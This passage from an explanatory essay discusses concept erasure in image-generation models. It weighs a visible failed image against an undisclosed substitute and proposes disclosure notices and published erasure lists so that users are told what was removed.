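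*EraseAnything++* (2026) reports a user study that rates image quality separately from erasure and preservation. Its method had the most balanced ratings and did better than UCE on image quality, but a comparison of whole methods can't show how much the anchor contributed. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) is a shared library with 12 erasure methods and nine measures, including image quality. Running the same method with several anchors in such a library, and rating the images for erased prompts, would fill much of this gap.

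### A visible gap or a silent substitute

Stable Diffusion's original safety checker returned a black image, which nobody could mistake for the picture they requested. A weight edit could imitate this with an anchor such as "a blank grey card".

The main argument for making the failure obvious is honesty. A user who types "corgi" and receives a dachshund may not realise that the picture is wrong. The mistake matters more when one politician's name produces another politician. An obvious failure lets people look for another tool or object to an erasure they consider mistaken. If the substitution isn't disclosed, they may keep rewording the prompt because they think it was unclear.

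However, a distorted image is a poor way to be honest with users about a deliberate restriction, because they can't tell it from accidental damage. Bent limbs and garbled textures look like ordinary model errors, and EraseBench found similar defects in images of concepts that nobody meant to remove.

A smooth substitute is more useful when the erased concept is a small part of the request. Someone who wants an illustration of a busy street with a MacBook on a café table will probably accept another laptop. A substitute is also useful when users trigger an erasure by accident. *Erasing with Precision* cites a finding from the Six-CD benchmark that the prompt "model, an oil painting" produces a nude about 13% of the time. A clothed sitter would satisfy many people who typed that prompt, while a grey card would leave them without a picture because of nudity they hadn't requested.

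Another argument for a natural-looking substitute is that an edit tends to shift related concepts in the same direction as the erased one. If "corgi" is redirected to a grey card, beagles might also fade or lose detail. Redirecting to an obviously failed image would therefore be safest when the edit barely affects related concepts.

Developers can avoid part of this tradeoff by separating the notice from the picture. The edited weights could produce an ordinary laptop while the application displays a message that the model can't draw MacBooks. Anyone who ran the downloaded model without the application would still get the ordinary laptop, but without the message. The application would also need to recognise synonyms and indirect descriptions, or users would see some substitutions without being told.

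A published list of erased concepts and their anchors would also help people who run the model themselves. Such a list works well for products and cartoon characters, but naming people who asked for removal could draw attention to them. For private individuals, a general notice that the model may replace real people with invented ones would tell users about the practice without naming anyone.
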